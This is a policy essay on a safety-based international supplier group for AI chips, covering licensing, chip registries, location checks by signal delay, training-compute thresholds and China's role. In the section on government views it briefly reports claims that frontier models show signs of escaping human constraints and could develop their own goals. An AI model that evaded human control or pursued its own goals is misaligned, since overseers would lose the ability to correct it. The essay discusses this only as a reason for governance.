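Naming China does the most harm to relations with China. The November rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese customer gains nothing by accepting inspections. The Chinese government therefore has little reason to help catch smugglers and strong reason to pay for replacement chips and tools. It can also retaliate against smaller suppliers. In 2025 it blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch-based company, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. That dispute was over control of the company, but it showed how exposed the Dutch are. A rule that China could satisfy might reduce these problems if China believed the offer.

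European objections to the MATCH Act are mostly about sovereignty. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology, but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Sjoerdsma has made the same complaint (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). European officials trying to persuade Congress have good reason to play down any disagreement over China, so their statements may understate it. Still, the Netherlands would make the same complaint about a law that forced it to adopt American safety standards within 150 days.

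A new purpose wouldn't make the costs equal either, since ASML would lose just as much money in orders. A neutral rule could change who bears the loss, for instance by letting some Chinese factories buy machines under inspection while restricting what factories in friendly countries can buy. American toolmakers would still object if their foreign competitors faced looser limits.

Commercial bargaining would probably continue too. The Trump administration licensed the H200 in return for money. As part of a trade truce with China, it also suspended for a year from November 2025 a rule extending its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms (Federal Register, 2025). In both cases, the coalition's leader relaxed its own controls, and a government can trade away a safety rule just as easily. The United States sought an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules despite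 the group's neutral purpose.

These causes overlap. The United States resorts to pressure partly because the Dutch fear China less than it does. If both governments came to believe that badly controlled AI threatened them equally, Washington would need less pressure to get the same refusals, but new wording alone wouldn't convince them of that.

Controls with a broader purpose could also create opponents that a China-only rule doesn't have. The 2025 tiered rule limited sales to many countries on good terms with Washington, and some of them joined the industry in protesting it. A China-only rule doesn't affect those buyers, which may be one reason Washington has found it easier to keep.

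## What a safety-based supplier group for AI chips would need

Since 2024, researchers have proposed chip controls based on danger instead of nationality, openly modelled on the regimes for nuclear, missile and chemical goods. The proposals have many mechanisms in common, such as licences and chip tracking. They differ most over whether American and Chinese developers would also have to obey the limits.

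### Three plans and how they would work

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspection. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful models and check whether countries enforced them. The parties would sell leading chips in large quantities only to countries that met the standards. A country that fell short could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield would build the agreement in four steps:

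1. Every leading chip gets a unique identity, and companies report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Each holder answers for the chips in its custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add features to the chips, such as location checks and limits on networking.
4. The parties withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

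The registry, audits and chip features would work just as well for a control aimed at China, so governments could build most of the system without making access to chips depend on safety.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as precedents for what they call compute security. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare each data centre's declared stock with its actual stock and make sure nobody resold chips declared obsolete. The chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone moved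 them across a forbidden border.

In this plan, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear of sabotage rather than chip controls to restrain the United States and China. They expect this to work because each country could disable a project that the other hoped would give it lasting dominance.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations. Each chip would have a limited allowance of operations, after which it would stop or slow down sharply until an authority renewed the allowance. Governments would also cap chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. Exports would be governed by a common control list and national licensing, as under the Wassenaar Arrangement,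 with an added quota for each buyer. But Al Ramiah and colleagues think voluntary rules would fail because governments and companies have so much to gain from breaking them, so they want a binding treaty with inspectors.

| Plan | Danger it addresses | Limits on American and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Unsafe or insecure training in any country | Yes, if their country takes part |
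| Compute security | Terrorists and small hostile states | None from chip controls |
| Pause button | Any training run above an agreed size | The same ceiling as everyone else |

### How chips compare with weapons inputs

| | Nuclear dual-use goods | Large missiles | Chemical precursors | Leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each item | Include states outside the MTCR | Much of the ordinary chemical industry | One to three companies at many steps |
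| What the rule measures | Technical specifications | Range and payload | The chemical itself | Computing power |
| Civilian demand | Many industries | Space programmes, for similar rockets | Makers of pesticides and plastics | Most buyers |
| Use from another country | No | No | No | Yes, by renting |
| International checks after sale | IAEA inspectors, at declared nuclear sites | None by the MTCR | Chemical weapons inspectors, at declared plants | None yet |

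The small number of suppliers is the best argument for a chip group. A buyer refused by one pump manufacturer can try others, but only ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. With so few suppliers, a joint refusal has a high p in the inequality for supplier restraint, but each supplier is also harder to replace. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could lose several of its 48 members without much effect on the market, while a chip group without the Netherlands or Taiwan would control very little.

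Chips also differ from most listed goods because the danger depends on quantity. One H200 can't train a leading model, but many thousands together can. The number needed is

N = C ÷ (r × u × t)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, r is the number that one chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. An H200 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, it completes about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ needs about 16,000 chips.

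A company could buy 16,000 chips in many small orders from different dealers. Officials would notice only if they added up everything that all the members had approved for that customer. The nuclear, missile and chemical groups mainly share refusals. A chip group would also have to share approvals, for example through Belfield's registry.

The threshold would also become outdated quickly. Suppose better algorithms halve the number of operations needed for a given ability each year, and new chips are twice as fast after three years. A developer would then need about 1,000 chips to reach an ability that once took 16,000. The group would miss this dangerous training run if it kept its old threshold. Lowering the threshold eightfold would catch the run, but an order of only about 1,000 new chips would then need a licence, which would affect many more ordinary customers. The MTCR has had less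 trouble with this because its 500-kilogram limit reflects the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, which changes slowly.

A safety rule loses more of its effectiveness with age than a rule meant to preserve a lead over China. If algorithms improve everywhere, the country with more chips can still stay ahead. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to train, whichever country is ahead.

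Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power. In a group that decides by consensus, any one member could block a revision. To keep the threshold current, the members could agree at the start that it falls every year unless they all vote to stop it.

Civilian demand is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because a narrow rule would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. Belfield estimates that leading AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But most customers for these chips have lawful business, and the same chips can run a shop's chatbot or help plan a cyberattack. Officials can't separate these uses with a control list, so they would depend on what they knew about each buyer, as they do with chemicals.

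Renting out chips can be a safer way to supply computing power than selling them, although it is often treated as a loophole and can be one. When a foreign customer rents chips, the owner keeps the hardware, can see how much of it the customer uses and can cut the customer off. Nuclear suppliers have a similar reason for preferring to sell enriched fuel instead of enrichment plants. But a customer can spread its work across several providers, who would have to compare records to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, as 58 separate jobs.

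Trained models are much easier to move than weapons. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI governance, says that three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, have published the full weights of models close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a single large hard drive at one byte each. Anyone who downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it, and Ansari notes that adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. Chip limits would still restrict how many copies someone could run. But a supplier group that controlled chips and ignored the release of weights would leave a gap, much as a nuclear group would if it controlled centrifuges but let members publish the blueprints.

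### Checking chips after delivery

An exporter can't ask a valve where it is, but it may soon be able to ask a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server can't exceed

d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip 2,500 kilometres away, roughly the distance to Shenzhen, would need nearly 17. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

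Location is much easier to check than use. A chip may be in the right building and still be training a forbidden model. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on computing, and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed:

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres, reading cloud billing records, measuring electricity use | Usable now |
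| Checking a chip's location by signal delay, registering chips | Needs engineering work |
| Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, built-in off-switches | Needs research |
| Requiring several governments to approve a run cryptographically | Speculative |

A system for counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. Even if chipmakers had begun in April 2026, it would not be widely in place until some time between late 2031 and 2034.

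Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs ordinary companies more than compliance would and leaves evidence if a government tries it. Similarly, IAEA inspectors can't stop a state from breaking a seal, but they can see that it has done so.

So a group founded soon would have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres. That is feasible because the largest ones use enormous amounts of power and are visible from space, but it would go further than anything the MTCR or the Australia Group has done. Inspectors would have trouble with smaller sites, and Ansari reports that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, but the method is improving.

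### An order for 50,000 chips

Suppose the five main suppliers (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) have founded a group and adopted a neutral rule adapted from the nuclear guidelines. Any order that would let a buyer perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs a licence. The buyer must say what it will use the chips for and must not pass them on without consent. Its country must also open all its large data centres, including military ones, to inspectors, which is the equivalent of full-scope nuclear safeguards.

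In a hypothetical case, a French cloud company orders 50,000 H200s. The chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times the limit, so the order needs a licence. The American officials handling it find nothing wrong with the company, which wants to rent the chips to European businesses, has a list of customers and accepts location checks. Under present American rules, such a buyer would have little difficulty buying the chips unless it served Chinese companies.

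The officials then look at the country. In this example, the French defence ministry runs a closed site with 24,000 chips of the same type and won't admit foreign inspectors. France therefore fails the full-scope condition, and the rule requires a refusal, although France is an American ally and nobody suspects the cloud company of wrongdoing.

At this point France would ask for an exemption like India's. It could offer to separate its civilian data centres from its military ones and open all the civilian ones to inspection. Nvidia would want the sale, and the US government would want to keep France as a partner. The United States would press the other suppliers to agree, and they would have to decide whether to block a friendly country. In a group of five, a lone objector would face that pressure without allies.

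The exemption could weaken the rule even if France kept every promise. Suppose half the chips at the closed site serve university researchers and the ministry uses the other 12,000, which can perform about 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, below the limit. Once the new data centre opens, the researchers move there and the ministry has all 24,000 chips, which can perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, above the limit. No imported chip has entered a military site, so the inspectors have nothing to report. Critics of the Indian exemption raised the same problem about uranium.

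The group could instead let every country keep a closed site of up to 12,000 chips, counted through the registry. France would then have to open the rest of its site or give up some chips. This neutral exception would be better than one that names France, but neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese army would be likely to accept such a low limit.

The biggest request for an exemption would probably come from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so H200s sent to an American data centre are Taiwanese exports. A neutral rule would apply to them, and Taiwan would have to ask whether the United States had opened its military data centres to inspection.

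### Whether governments fear the same danger

Suppliers will accept the burden of such a rule only if they agree on the harm it is meant to prevent. By late 2026, leaders were discussing that harm much more openly.

Britain gave the clearest warning. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) described a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not propose any limit on chips. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute saw "significant limitations"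 in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

In the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The same essay condemns unilateral export controls and "club-style" groups that bypass the United Nations. Most of the world would see a new chip group as one of these clubs. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, says that AI must always stay under human control, but it favors working through the UN and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

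These texts may not represent a change of policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Chinese government safety framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. But it also reports that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

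The American evidence is thinner. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

All this suggests that h, the harm each government expects, is rising in several countries. But none of the statements commits a government to give up a sale or a training run, and such a commitment would be much stronger evidence. The US tiered rule of January 2025 would have limited sales even to friendly countries, but the US government abandoned it.

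The governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, rather than Britain and China, would have to refuse most of the orders. A British warning doesn't show that these four would give up revenue for the same reason. Japan and South Korea at least belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, where their experts can compare evidence about dangerous models with American and British colleagues.

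### Whose developers the limits would bind

A chip group could copy the NPT's exception for five nuclear-weapon states by exempting developers in the leading countries. Whether this makes sense depends on which danger the group is meant to address.

Exempting the United States and China makes sense if the danger is terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Both governments want to keep such tools from terrorists, and neither has to stop its own research to do so. But the exemption defeats the purpose if the danger is a system that nobody can control, because the companies most likely to build one are American and Chinese. A group that let them continue while refusing chips to Brazil would be unfair and would leave most of the danger in place.

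Limits on the strongest states have little precedent. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the political scientist Robert Trager said that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology that they thought was very important for their security and had no military substitute for. The 1972 treaty on missile defences comes close to being an exception, but each superpower could still deter the other with its offensive missiles.

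For similar reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold. Armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues answer that governments can build ways to verify compliance. They may be right in the long run, but Ansari's timetable doesn't have the most useful tools in wide use until the 2030s.

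Until then, reciprocal limits could cover only what inspectors can see, such as the number of chips at the largest sites and the rules that developers follow there. Belfield's plan, which is closest to this, requires each party to regulate its own developers, for example through risk assessments before large training runs and model tests before release. If the US government asked Brazil to accept such rules, it could then point to the same rules at home.

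### Where China would fit

The nuclear group needed the Soviet Union as a major supplier, and its rules did not restrict the Soviet arsenal. China, by contrast, probably has few leading AI chips to export, so its refusal to sell them would add little to p today. China matters mainly because it develops AI models and publishes their weights, and a safety-based group would have to ask it for restraint in both activities.

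The superpowers also had roughly equal strategic arsenals when they cooperated, whereas China would have to accept limits while the United States had more and better chips. A common ceiling on training would restrict the leading American developers most. A rule that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead, and China would have good reason to reject it.

Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies, without China, is more likely. He cites hostility between the United States and China, China's resentment of the present controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that his plan would still be better for China than the 2024 policy, because China could regain access to leading chips by accepting inspection.

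That offer has since lost some of its value. The United States now licenses H200 sales to China, and the Chinese government restricts how many its companies may buy. China might want advanced chipmaking tools more, but those would also help it do without foreign suppliers, who would then lose their leverage to require inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more modest form of cooperation. If the United States tracked its chips as carefully as nuclear material, China might do the same with its own, because neither country gains if terrorists obtain them. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical weapons materials in Russia for the same reason. China could track its chips without joining a group, getting a veto or admitting American inspectors.

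Full membership would raise a problem that the nuclear group never had. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but belongs to none of the existing supplier groups, and China would object to any group that treated Taiwan as a state. The group could instead admit Taiwan as a separate customs territory, as the World Trade Organization did, where China is also a member. China's veto would be a bigger problem, because China would have reason to use it to keep the control list short.

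In the nuclear case, the superpowers first reached an understanding with each other in the NPT, and the London group came several years later. The same order may be the most workable for AI. The United States and China could begin by agreeing on a few limits for their largest data centres and on which model weights nobody should publish. The five suppliers could then apply matching conditions to everyone else, with China as an adherent. If the suppliers founded the group first, Beijing would probably see it as another version of the present controls, regardless of any safety language in its charter.

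### Whether chips are still worth controlling

Some critics think that a group built around chips would control the wrong thing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread and that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors despite the controls. It concludes that people will get round any single point of control, and recommends combining limits on training, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use the finished models.

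This is strong evidence against relying on chips to keep China behind. It is weaker evidence against a safety rule, which could do some good by revealing and slowing the largest training runs. Efficient developers still benefit from more chips, so the most powerful models are likely to come from places that have both efficient developers and many chips. Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less attractive if computing power stopped driving progress. The layers Chatham House recommends are also compatible with a supplier group, and Belfield's plan uses chips mainly to get countries to adopt such rules.

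Another objection is that off-switches and location locks would give a few chip-producing states control over other countries' data centres. The IAEA can report a violation but can't turn off a reactor. Ansari describes a proposal to require the consent of several governments before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked it out in detail. A group could instead leave out the off-switches and rely on the threat of refusing future sales. That threat has some force because chips become outdated within a few years and buyers need new ones.

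Safety rules could also protect the leading companies from competition. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but says they should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Proponents can reply that a high threshold affects only the few companies able to train the largest models. But the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and the rules would then cover smaller competitors, which would find the paperwork harder to handle.

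Critics also doubt that the rewards for joining would be large enough. Many countries joined the nuclear regime partly because the IAEA helps them with medicine and power stations. In 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which countries that accepted controls would get easier access to powerful models. Carl Robichaud of the foundation Longview Philanthropy wasn't sure the incentive would work, because companies were likely to spread AI's benefits without an international agency. Chinese companies have since released free models, which strengthens his point.

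Robichaud was more hopeful about institutions, noting that the systems for controlling nuclear weapons began weak and improved over time. A chip group would have less time to improve. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 17 years from its first meeting to adopt full-scope safeguards. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about 130,000 in that time.
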